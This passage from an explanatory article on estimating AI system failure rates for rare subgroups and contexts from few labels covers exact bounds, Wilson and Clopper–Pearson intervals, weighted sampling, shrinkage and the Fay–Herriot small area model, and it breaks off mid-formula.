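# Estimating AI failure rates on rare groups and contexts from little data

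## Why failure rates on rare slices are hard to know

Evaluators of AI systems usually report an average, such as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Performance can be very different from that average for speakers of one language, one kind of patient or one unusual way of using the system. It is hard to estimate in these cases because the test data often contain only a few examples of each. Both machine learning researchers and survey statisticians work on this problem, and government statisticians have long produced figures for counties and small populations from a handful of respondents each.

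In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, using 5,000 hospital records from a dataset on diabetes care. They split the records by sex, age and ethnicity into 32 subgroups. Women account for 2,689 of the records, women over 80 for 620, and Hispanic women over 80 for 6. Of the 32 subgroups, 8 have fewer than 10 records and nearly half have fewer than 25.

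If the model misjudges one of those six patients, the observed failure rate is 17%, but it is far from clear how well that estimates the true rate.

### What the evaluator is estimating, and how far off it can be

A *slice* is a defined part of a system's use, such as one language, user group or context. (Survey statisticians call it a "domain" or "small area".) The *failure rate* of a slice, written θ, is the share of its cases on which the system fails by some stated criterion. A *label* is a trusted grade of one case. In the hospital data, labels are free because the records show after 30 days who returned. Elsewhere they cost money. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 in usage fees to run one language model through HELM, a large benchmark suite whose questions mostly have known answers. Open-ended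 answers add the cost of a human grader.

A *direct estimate* of θ uses only the slice's own labels. The simplest one divides failures by labels, which is where the 17% came from. It can go wrong in two ways. If the evaluator could repeat the whole exercise many times with fresh samples, the estimates would have some average, and the gap between that average and the true θ is the *bias*. The *variance* measures how widely the individual estimates scatter around their own average. The *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, is the sum of the two:

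mean squared error = bias² + variance

With a simple random sample from the slice, the direct estimate has no bias, so all of its error is variance. For n independent labels the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, and its square root, the *standard error*, is the typical size of a miss. Here is what happens to it when the true failure rate is 10%:

| Labels in the slice | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of seeing no failures at all |
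|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | practically zero |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.003% |
| 25 | 6.0 | 7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 35% |
| 6 | 12.2 | 53% |

Cutting the number of labels to a quarter doubles the standard error. If a system fails one time in ten, the standard error with six labels is larger than the failure rate itself, and an evaluator will more likely than not see no failures. Six labels can only produce estimates of 0%, 17%, 33% and so on, so the estimate can never equal the true rate of 10%. The formula also slightly understates the error when some records come from the same person. The 73,988 admissions from which Herlihy and colleagues drew their sample come from 55,157 people, and two records of the same woman provide less information than records of two women would.

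tidymodels' tutorial *Fair prediction of hospital readmission* shows this scatter in a version of the same hospital data. It splits each ethnic group's records at random into ten parts and computes the share of patients in each part who returned to hospital. The standard deviation across the ten parts was 0.4 percentage points for the 53,491 white patients and 3.0 points for the 497 Asian patients, who had only about 50 records in each part. The two groups' overall return rates were nearly the same (9.0% and 8.3%), so most of the difference in scatter comes from the size of the parts.

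Some measures can be undefined on a small slice. The false negative rate, for instance, is the share of returning patients whom the model did not flag, so it is undefined when no patient returned. About 9% of patients in these data returned. If Hispanic women over 80 return at that rate, six records will include no returning patient 57% of the time. Herlihy and colleagues had to adjust their definition of mean squared error to allow for such cases.

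A single number conveys none of this, so statisticians report an *interval*, a range meant to contain the true value. The *coverage* of a procedure for making intervals is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time, and simulation can test whether it does. An evaluator worried about failures cares most about the top end of the interval, and may want only an *upper bound*, a value that the true failure rate exceeds with no more than a stated small probability, under stated assumptions.

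One of those assumptions concerns how cases were chosen for labeling. In a *probability sample*, every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Graded conversations from a deployed product often aren't a probability sample, because they reach the grader after a user complains or a filter flags them. Kawano and colleagues imitated this problem with PRISM, a set of conversations with language models in which the users had graded the answers themselves. They made answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be picked as the others, then computed averages as though they had picked at random. The bias did not shrink as the number of labels grew, since more labels reduce only the variance, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

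Even a large dataset can contain too few cases from a rare slice to give a reliable estimate. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) uses more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to examine where two medical risk models disagree about the same patients. Only the broad group of cardiac patients had enough observations for a statistically distinguishable result. The estimate for a narrower group, defined by age as well as cardiac diagnosis, was high but too uncertain to act on. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns survey answers that language models generate in place of human respondents, argues that thirty human respondents in a subgroup cannot support a strong claim in either direction. At a failure rate of 10%, thirty labels leave a standard error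 of 5.5 percentage points, which is too large to detect modest differences, although thirty labels would be enough to identify a slice that failed most of the time.

### Rare traffic, few labels and rare failures

People say "we have very little data on this" about situations that need different remedies. Suppose a customer-support assistant handles a million conversations a month, 1,000 of them in Welsh.

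Welsh is rare in the assistant's traffic. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would include about five in Welsh, and even if the assistant failed in every Welsh conversation, the overall failure rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a language filter would find the 1,000 Welsh conversations, and if the company can pay a Welsh speaker to grade 400 of them, the failure rate is no longer hard to estimate, even though Welsh is still rare in the traffic.

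Labels can be scarce even for a common slice, because the evaluator's budget limits how many cases can be labeled. Suppose 100,000 conversations a month, a tenth of the total, concern contract terms, and only a lawyer can tell whether the answers are right. The evaluator may well have only twenty labels.

Failures can also be rare within a slice that has plenty of labeled conversations. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in one English conversation out of 10,000. A sample of 5,000 English labels will contain no such case about 61% of the time. The standard error is only around 0.014 percentage points, but that is larger than the rate being estimated. If the company needs to know that the rate is under 1%, 5,000 labels with no failures are enough, but they provide little assurance when a single failure could kill someone.

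The methods in the literature mostly address a shortage of labels. Slices that are rare in traffic often motivate these methods, because labeling a random sample of traffic yields few labels for those slices. The methods tend to be weakest when failures are rare too.

### Cases on record and cases to come

"The failure rate for Hispanic women over 80" has two possible meanings, and the uncertainty is different for each.

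The failure rate on a slice may mean the rate over a fixed set of recorded cases, which is how Kawano and colleagues set up the problem. A slice consists of N recorded cases, and θ is the average of all N grades, including those for cases nobody has looked at yet. Uncertainty arises only because the evaluator hasn't labeled every case. Labeling n of the N cases multiplies the standard error by roughly √(1 − n/N), so the error is zero when n = N.

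The failure rate may instead mean the rate over future use, in which case the recorded cases are only a sample. If the 5,000 diabetes records have the same make-up as the full set of 73,988 admissions, about 90 admissions in the full set belong to Hispanic women over 80. An evaluator who checks all 90 knows the failure rate for those admissions exactly. But if that rate is near 10%, it still has a standard error of about 3 percentage points as an estimate for future patients, even assuming they resemble past ones. A difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system handles in use is called *distribution shift*.

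*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, plots both for a selection of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. When a percentage isn't labelled, readers can't tell which kind of accuracy is being compared.

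Recorded cases are the right target for investigating how a system treated particular people, while future cases are the right target for deciding whether to release it. Kawano and colleagues favor the recorded cases partly because intervals for them remain meaningful when users and systems change. This is true, but the intervals stay valid because they don't cover the changed conditions.

### How reporting by subgroup became standard

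Breaking results down by group is older than modern AI. The US Food and Drug Administration requires it for clinical trials, and face-recognition researchers were doing it in the early 2000s. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the practice prominent in AI. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

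Buolamwini and Gebru could measure this because they built a test set with a larger share of darker-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of one existing set of test faces and 7.4% of another. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and 21.3% of these showed darker-skinned women. With about 270 such faces, the standard error on a failure rate of 34.7% is about 3 points.

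Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) gave the practice its usual name in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. A *disaggregated evaluation* assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people. To show why this matters, they give the example of a test set with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong scores 90% overall. The European Union's AI Act now requires a system's technical documentation to cover "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", according to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page.

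None of this produced labels for small groups, and Barocas and colleagues warned that test sets seldom hold enough data on groups that are rare or that combine several attributes. Analysts have mostly responded by dropping such groups or merging them. The diabetes data came from *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014). The original file distinguished Asian and Hispanic patients, but the published analysis has only African American, Caucasian, "Other" and missing. The tidymodels tutorial also merges groups. Its "Other" category holds 5,137 hospital stays, and the largest share (1,946) are by people whose race nobody recorded. Official statistics often do the same. *Data Disaggregation*, a page from the National Congress of American Indians, uses the phrase "Asterisk Nation" for American Indians and Alaska Natives, because tables often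 print an asterisk in place of their figure.

Merging slices is appealing because it can lower the mean squared error. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, compare two extremes. A slice's own average is unbiased but can be inaccurate when the slice has few cases. The average over everybody is biased for any slice whose rate differs from it, but has much lower variance. Suppose a slice fails 20% of the time and the overall rate, known almost exactly, is 10%. Using the overall rate for the slice gives a squared error of 0.10² = 0.01. The direct estimate has a variance of 0.16/n, which is 0.027 at six labels and falls to 0.01 at sixteen. So with fewer than sixteen labels the overall rate has the smaller mean squared error, even though it understates the slice's failure rate by half.

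### Four ways to proceed

An evaluator can use only the slice's own labels, computing exact bounds from them and collecting new labels where they are most needed. A second approach pulls each noisy direct estimate toward a value predicted from the other slices, a method known in official statistics as small area estimation. A third adds an automated grader, such as a language model that scores answers, and uses a few human labels to correct its mistakes. The last bounds how high the failure rate could be in any slice above a given size, without assuming that slices are alike.

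The approaches disagree on whether rare slices resemble common ones closely enough for data from the common ones to inform estimates for the rare ones. They also disagree on whether an estimate that is accurate on average across slices is good enough for the people in any single slice, and on what still holds when the system is used by people who differ from those in the test. It is an open question whether a slice's few labels can ever show that an estimate is wrong if the estimate rests mainly on data from elsewhere.

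## Relying on the slice's own data: exact bounds and targeted sampling

An evaluator with ten or twenty labels from a slice can put an upper bound on the slice's failure rate without knowing anything about other slices. The main argument for this bound is that it assumes only that the labeled cases are a random sample from the slice and that one case's outcome doesn't affect another's. If the system handles a language unusually badly, the bound for its speakers is still as valid as the one for English speakers, whereas an estimate that borrows from English data may be badly wrong. Anyone who knows the number of labels and the number of failures can also check the bound by recomputing it.

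### What a clean record rules out

The simplest case is a slice with no observed failures. If the true failure rate is θ, each case passes with probability 1 − θ, so all n labeled cases pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The larger θ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The evaluator picks a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the θ at which a clean record has exactly that probability:

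(1 − θ)ⁿ = α, which gives θ = 1 − α^(1/n)

With ten labels and α = 5%, this comes to 25.9%. If the slice's true failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in ten labels would be less than 5%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a shortcut in 1983, the "rule of three". Unless n is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

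| Labels, none of them failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. No series included a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on series size. Eypasch adds that a higher bound from a smaller series doesn't mean the operation was more dangerous there. Similarly, if Welsh has ten clean labels and English has 300, the Welsh bound is 26 times as high, but that isn't evidence that the system does worse in Welsh.

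These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is that the true rate lies above the bound. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to this one-sided calculation. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so after 30 clean labels its upper end is 11.6% rather than 9.5%.

The formula is meant for future cases. For a fixed set of recorded cases it is a little too cautious, because each label also leaves one fewer case in doubt. If an evaluator labels 30 of 90 recorded hospital admissions and finds no failures, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 7 failures among the 90, or 7.8%.

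### Intervals when some cases fail

Suppose 3 of 20 labeled cases fail. The standard textbook interval, called the *normal approximation* or Wald interval, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. Twenty observations are too few for that here, and the interval starts below zero. If none of the 20 cases fail, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, which would imply that the system never fails.

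The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the exact probability of each possible count. For three failures in 20, its upper end is the failure rate at which three or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which three or more would. The *Wilson interval* still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate θ. It includes every θ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Because this standard error depends on θ rather than on the observed share, the interval has some width even when the sample contains no failures.

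| Two-sided 95% interval | 0 failures in 20 | 3 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 30.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 5.2% to 36.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 3.2% to 37.9% |

The normal approximation's 95% interval often misses the true failure rate. If that rate is 10%, a sample of ten labels has no failures 35% of the time, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%, so it contains the true rate only 65% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated language model tests with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

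Coverage can even fall as labels accumulate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 labels and 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because failures come in whole numbers. The interval just reaches 0.5% after one failure in 591 cases but falls just short after one in 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one failure, and with 592 labels the interval misses the true rate in all of them.

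*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares the methods in simulations for evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations. The simulated systems passed between 2% and 98% of the time. With 15 cases, the normal approximation averaged 69% coverage. Across all sample sizes, the Wilson interval averaged 95% coverage but fell to 91% in its worst case. Clopper–Pearson averaged 98% and never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's.

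Arawjo, Bowyer and colleagues, and Brown and colleagues all recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, and the last two also recommend similar Bayesian intervals. Wilson suits someone who reports many results and wants coverage to be right on average, but it is a less obvious choice for a safety claim about one slice. If ten labels show no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 21% with Wilson and 26% with Clopper–Pearson. If the true rate were just above 21%, ten labels would show no failures 9% of the time, so the Wilson bound would be too low nearly twice as often as the stated 5%. Clopper–Pearson keeps this risk at or below 5% for any true rate, even with very few labels, although evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

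### The price of many slices

If an evaluator computes bounds for 50 slices and each bound may have a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 92%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of slices, which leaves 0.1% for each. After 30 clean labels, the bound becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/30), or 20.6%, instead of 9.5%. To get back to 9.5%, the evaluator needs 70 clean labels per slice, or 3,500 in total rather than 1,500. Increasing the number of slices tenfold, to 500, raises the bound after 30 clean labels only to 26%. Arawjo prefers the related Šidák correction for comparing several models at once, but here it would lower the 50-slice bound by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

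Whether the evaluator needs a correction depends on the claim. If a company will release an assistant only when all 50 bounds are below 10%, it can use the uncorrected bounds. If the assistant fails in Welsh more than 10% of the time, the Welsh bound will block the release at least 95% of the time, whatever happens in the other slices. The company needs the correction if it publishes the 50 bounds as all true at once, or announces which slices passed.

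Almost no assistant would pass the release rule, which is a separate problem. With 30 labels per slice, a single failure raises a slice's bound to 14.9%, so an assistant could pass only with no failures in all 1,500 labels. An assistant that failed 1% of the time in every slice would produce about 15 failures and would practically never pass.

### Directing labels to small slices

The bound after a clean record shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so an evaluator can tighten it by labeling more cases from the small slices. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the cases into slices and draws a chosen number at random from each. In the customer-support example, a random sample of 5,000 would include five or so Welsh conversations. Even if all of them were clean, they would bound the Welsh failure rate at only 45%. If the evaluator instead draws 300 of the month's 1,000 Welsh conversations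 and 4,700 others, a clean record bounds the Welsh rate at 1%, and the standard error of the overall failure rate grows by only about 3%.

How to divide a labeling budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Sampling in proportion to traffic works well for estimating the overall average but leaves few labels for small slices. Sampling the same number from each slice gives equal standard errors if the failure rates are equal, but they usually differ. Because the variance of the estimate is θ(1 − θ)/n, a slice that fails 20% of the time needs about eight times as many labels as one that fails 2% of the time to reach the same standard error.

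The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance and might estimate them from a pilot batch. This can fail in the same way as the normal approximation: if ten pilot labels show no failures, the estimated variance is zero and the slice appears to need no more labels. The evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of labels for every slice. If the pilot results determine how many more labels a slice gets, the simple bound loses its guarantee when computed from all the labels together. Computing it from the second batch alone avoids this.

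Stratifying also requires knowing which slice each case belongs to. A filter can identify text in Welsh, but few logs record whether a user is over 80 or has dyslexia. Without that information, the evaluator has to screen users, for instance by asking them a short question. If one user in 1,000 qualifies, finding 30 of them means screening about 30,000.

Screening can miss conversations that belong to the slice. Suppose the language filter finds 900 of the 1,000 Welsh conversations and misses 100 in which users mix Welsh and English. If the evaluator labels 300 of the 900 and finds no failures, the bound on the failure rate among the 900 is 1%. But the assistant might have failed in all 100 that the filter missed, so the bound for Welsh as a whole is nearly 11%. The evaluator can narrow the gap by also labeling some conversations that the filter scored as possibly Welsh.

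### Unequal chances of selection

Within a slice, an evaluator may want to look hardest where failures seem likely. Oversampling suspicious cases makes the raw share of failures too high, but an evaluator who knows each case's chance of selection can correct for this. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which dates from 1952, divides each outcome by that chance:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ yⱼ/πⱼ

N is the number of cases in the slice, and the sum runs over the labeled cases. For each labeled case j, yⱼ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πⱼ is the case's chance of selection. A case with a 1-in-20 chance of selection therefore counts for 20 cases. Kawano and colleagues use this as the basic direct estimator for each slice because it is unbiased over repeated samples and approaches the true rate as more cases are labeled.

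Suppose a safety classifier flags 100 of the 1,000 Welsh conversations as risky. The evaluator labels half of those and a twentieth of the rest:

| | Conversations | Labeled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The raw share of failures is 11 in 95, or 11.6%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Half of that estimate comes from a single unflagged failure, and if the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 2%.

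In this example, the targeting didn't help. The standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with about 1.9 for a simple random sample of 95 conversations. The classifier misses half the failures, and the evaluator has used more than half the labels on a tenth of the conversations. If the classifier had flagged 38 of the 40 failures, the same design would have had a standard error of about 0.8 points. So targeting helps when the evaluator has a good idea of where the failures are.

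The correction works only for a probability sample, because no weights can account for failures among cases that had no chance of selection. On benchmarks, too, carefully choosing questions can fail to improve on random sampling. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and others of methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few chosen questions. When the model being tested was more accurate than the models used to fit the predictor, none of the methods consistently beat the average score on a random subset.

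### Daily sampling at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used unequal selection probabilities every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy, which is in effect a failure rate for its moderation.

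Pinterest samples posts with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. It adds a small constant to the score so that every viewed post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy, and Pinterest checks a random subset of these labels against human reviewers. To compute the estimate, Pinterest divides each result by the post's selection probability, much as in the Welsh example.

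In three policy areas, using the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the scores narrowed the interval by about 46%, but relying on them too heavily widened it. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, a few posts with very small selection chances and very large weights dominated the estimate, and the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. When they simulated outdated risk scores, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates showed almost no bias, because the weights correct for selection even when the scores are inaccurate.

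Pinterest uses the same sample for every segment of its traffic. It stores how many of each sampled post's views came from each country or part of the site, so staff can compute a segment's rate without new labels. But this doesn't direct more labels toward small segments. If posts of a certain age receive 0.1% of views, sampling by views would put about ten of them in a daily sample of 10,000. Dobi and colleagues describe the uncertainty for segments as usable but don't report interval widths. For rare violations, they suggest larger samples, stratification, or pooling a week of data. Pooling would turn ten labels into 70 and make the interval about 2.6 times narrower if the rate stayed steady over the week.

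More labels from a language model also can't remove the model's own mistakes. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

### When the bounds are too wide to act on

In the hospital data, no failures among the six Hispanic women over 80 would give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate, which is of little use to a hospital. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that conservative upper bounds may also do harm when used in later calculations. Because they think it is "better to be candid than conservative", they recommend combining the data with whatever else is known.

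Suppose a company ranks languages by the upper bounds on their failure rates to decide where to spend money on repairs. Welsh, with no failures in ten labels, has a bound of 26%. Polish, with 30 failures in 300 labels, has a bound of about 13%. The company would fix Welsh first, although only Polish has shown any failures.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a related objection, that bounds become more pessimistic when analysts combine them. Suppose a system has to complete three steps that fail independently, and each step has 30 labels, none of them a failure. Combining the three bounds of 9.5% gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that at least one step fails. But three sets of 30 results without a failure are exactly as probable as 30 runs of the whole chain without a failure, so the same data bound that chance at 9.5%.

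These are good reasons not to treat an upper bound as a best guess, including in calculations, but they don't show that the bound overstates the uncertainty the labels leave. Ten labels will show no failures 90% of the time if the slice fails 1% of the time, and still 11% of the time if it fails 20% of the time, so ten clean labels alone can't rule out either rate. Anyone who reports a much narrower range at the same level of confidence has added information from elsewhere, such as other slices, an automated grader or earlier experience. That information may well be good, but the narrower range is only as reliable as that information.

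Wide intervals can also be enough for a decision. Three failures in 20 cases give a lower limit of 3%, so an evaluator can reject a system that must fail less than 1% of the time. The evaluator can also use the zero-failure formula to work out how many labels to collect: 59 with no failures bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 bring it below 1%. Some slices don't have that many cases. The full diabetes data has only about 90 admissions of Hispanic women over 80, and even with no failures on any of them, the bound for future patients would be 3.3%.

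## Borrowing from other slices: shrinkage and small area estimation

If 3 of 20 labeled Welsh responses are failures, the direct estimate of the Welsh failure rate is 15%. That is probably too high if the same assistant fails about 5% of the time in most other languages. Among 50 languages that all fail exactly 5% of the time, about four would show three or more failures in 20 labeled responses by chance. *Shrinkage* pulls each noisy slice estimate toward a value predicted from the other slices, and it pulls harder when the slice has fewer labels.

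### Stein's result

Suppose an evaluator has one noisy measurement for each of m slices. The obvious estimate for each slice is its own measurement. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) showed that when m is at least three, another estimator has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gave a simple formula for such an estimator.

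The basic version of their theorem requires independent, normally distributed measurements with the same known variance. It is easiest to express everything in units of the standard error. The evaluator picks any guess μ in advance and adds up the squared distances of the measurements yᵢ from it, which gives S. The estimate for slice i is then

θ̂ᵢ = μ + (1 − (m − 2)/S) × (yᵢ − μ)

If every true value equaled the guess μ, noise alone would make S about m, and the formula would move each measurement nearly all the way to μ. If the true values are far from μ, S is much larger than m and the measurements hardly move.

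The separate measurements have an expected total squared error of m. For the James–Stein estimator, this error is 2 if the guess is right for every slice, and it rises toward m as the true values move away from the guess. With 50 slices whose true values typically lie one standard error from the guess, the estimator cuts the expected error by at least 47%. If they typically lie three standard errors away, it cuts the error by at least 9%.

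James and Stein's theorem doesn't assume that the slices are alike, although the gain is small if they aren't. It concerns only the total error, so the estimate for any one slice can get worse. With only one or two slices, no estimator improves on the separate measurements for all possible true values. James and Stein also proved a version for variances estimated from data. They stated a similar result for measurements that aren't normal, but didn't prove it and had no explicit formula they could seriously recommend for that case.

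### Eighteen baseball players

Few people used the method at first. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey said a similar method would save no more than 10% in practice. Efron and Morris (1975) responded in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* by testing the method on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average (the share of his official turns at bat that produced a hit) after his first 45 turns in the 1970 season and tried to predict his average for the rest of the season.

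Efron and Morris transformed the averages to roughly equal variance, then shrank them toward the group mean instead of a guess made in advance, which changes m − 2 to m − 3 in the formula. Each player's own record got a weight of 0.209 and the group mean got 0.791. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group. He had hit 0.400 so far, the formula predicted 0.290, and he went on to hit 0.346. Baseball fans knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional, but the formula assumes the players are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes them.

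Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for a single member of the group can be as much as m/4 times that of its own average, or more than four times here. They suggest limiting how far any estimate can move. A limit of 0.68 standard errors cuts the worst case for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the error of his own average, while the group keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error. Clemente's estimate becomes 0.351. However, the limit raised the actual total error for these 18 players to about 5.8.

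Their second example, on toxoplasmosis (a parasitic infection) in 36 cities in El Salvador, has unequal sample sizes, as evaluation slices usually do. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above what its age structure predicted, but with a standard error of 30 points. The second-highest city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced these estimates to 3.5% and 19%, reversing their order. A company choosing the language in which to fix its model first could use the same correction.

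### The Fay–Herriot model

In the 1970s the US government shared federal revenue with local governments and needed to know income per person in each place, including places with fewer than 1,000 people. The 1970 census collected income data from only a sample of residents, so the figures for small places were very noisy. County averages were more stable but ignored differences between places in the same county. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the Census Bureau published a compromise between the two estimates that had a smaller average error than either. The Bureau adopted it for its updated income estimates, according to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012). It is still one of the standard methods of small area estimation.

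The Fay–Herriot model has two parts. The *sampling model* treats the direct estimate yᵢ as the true rate plus sampling error with variance dᵢ:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ ~ N(0, dᵢ)

The *linking model* treats the true rate as a regression prediction plus a departure particular to that slice:

θᵢ = xᵢ′β + vᵢ, where vᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here xᵢ lists known facts about the slice, β holds the regression coefficients that all slices share, and σ² is the variance between slices that the regression leaves unexplained. Statisticians call this a *hierarchical model*, because the slices' true rates themselves come from a distribution. If β and σ² are known, the best estimate is a weighted average:

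θ̂ᵢ = γᵢ yᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) xᵢ′β, where γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + dᵢ)

The *shrinkage weight* γ is the share of the estimate that comes from the slice's own data. It is close to 1 when the slice has plenty of labels and close to 0 when sampling error is much larger than the real differences between slices.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate β and σ² from the slices. The direct estimate for slice i should miss the regression line by about √(σ² + dᵢ), so Fay and Herriot divided each squared miss by σ² + dᵢ and chose the σ² that makes these ratios add up to the number of slices minus the number of regression coefficients. If the misses are no larger than sampling error alone would produce, the estimate of σ² is zero.

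### Three failures in twenty

In the Welsh example, suppose the typical failure rate across languages is 5% and the standard deviation between languages is 2 percentage points, so σ² = 0.02² = 0.0004. If we have no other facts about the languages, the regression prediction is 5%.

d = 0.05 × 0.95 / 20 = 0.002375

γ = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.002375) = 0.144

θ̂ = 0.144 × 15% + 0.856 × 5% = 6.4%

Rao and Rao (2026) explain in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation* that the mean squared error falls from d to γd when the model is right and its parameters are known. Here the typical error falls from 4.9 percentage points to 1.9. The Welsh labels contribute little to that improvement, because an evaluator who labeled no Welsh conversations and simply reported 5% would have a typical error of 2.0 points.

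These errors are averages over many languages. If the true failure rate for Welsh is 15%, the estimate will still average 6.4%, and an interval from the same model will almost always exclude the true rate.

The answer depends heavily on how much languages really differ. The table shows the estimate for a slice with an observed failure rate of 15%:

| Standard deviation between slices | 20 labels | 100 labels | 500 labels |
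|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.4% | 6.7% | 10.1% |
| 2 points | 6.4% | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| 5 points | 10.1% | 13.4% | 14.6% |

With a standard deviation of 2 points, Welsh would need about 119 labels before its own data got half the weight.

The value the estimate moves toward can matter even more. Suppose the regression includes how much text in each language the model saw in training. It then predicts a 12% failure rate for languages with as little text as Welsh, and the unexplained standard deviation falls to 1.5 points. The weight on the Welsh labels is only 0.04, but the same three failures now give an estimate of 12.1%, nearly twice the earlier one. So an evaluator with few labels per slice may gain more from a good predictor than from a few more labels.

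The regression may fit small slices badly because the usual fitting method gives more weight to slices with precise estimates. In the Welsh example, a language with 2,000 labels would have 6.5 times the influence of one with 20, even though the estimate for the language with 2,000 labels barely uses the regression. Rao and Rao describe an alternative, the *observed best predictor*, which Jiang, Nguyen and J. Sunil Rao proposed in 2011. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the estimated total error of the final predictions, so the slices that rely most on the regression influence it most. Its error can be much lower than the standard method's when the regression is wrong, and it does about as well when the regression is right and there are many slices.

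### Using information about individual cases

A *unit-level model* uses the individual cases in each slice, whereas the Fay–Herriot model needs only one estimate and one variance per slice. Battese, Harter and Fuller published the standard version in 1988, to estimate how much corn and soybeans farmers grew in 12 Iowa counties. Farmers had reported their crops for only a few plots in each county, but satellite images covered all the land.

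The model relates each plot's reported crop area yᵢⱼ to the satellite reading xᵢⱼ for that plot:

yᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ′β + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

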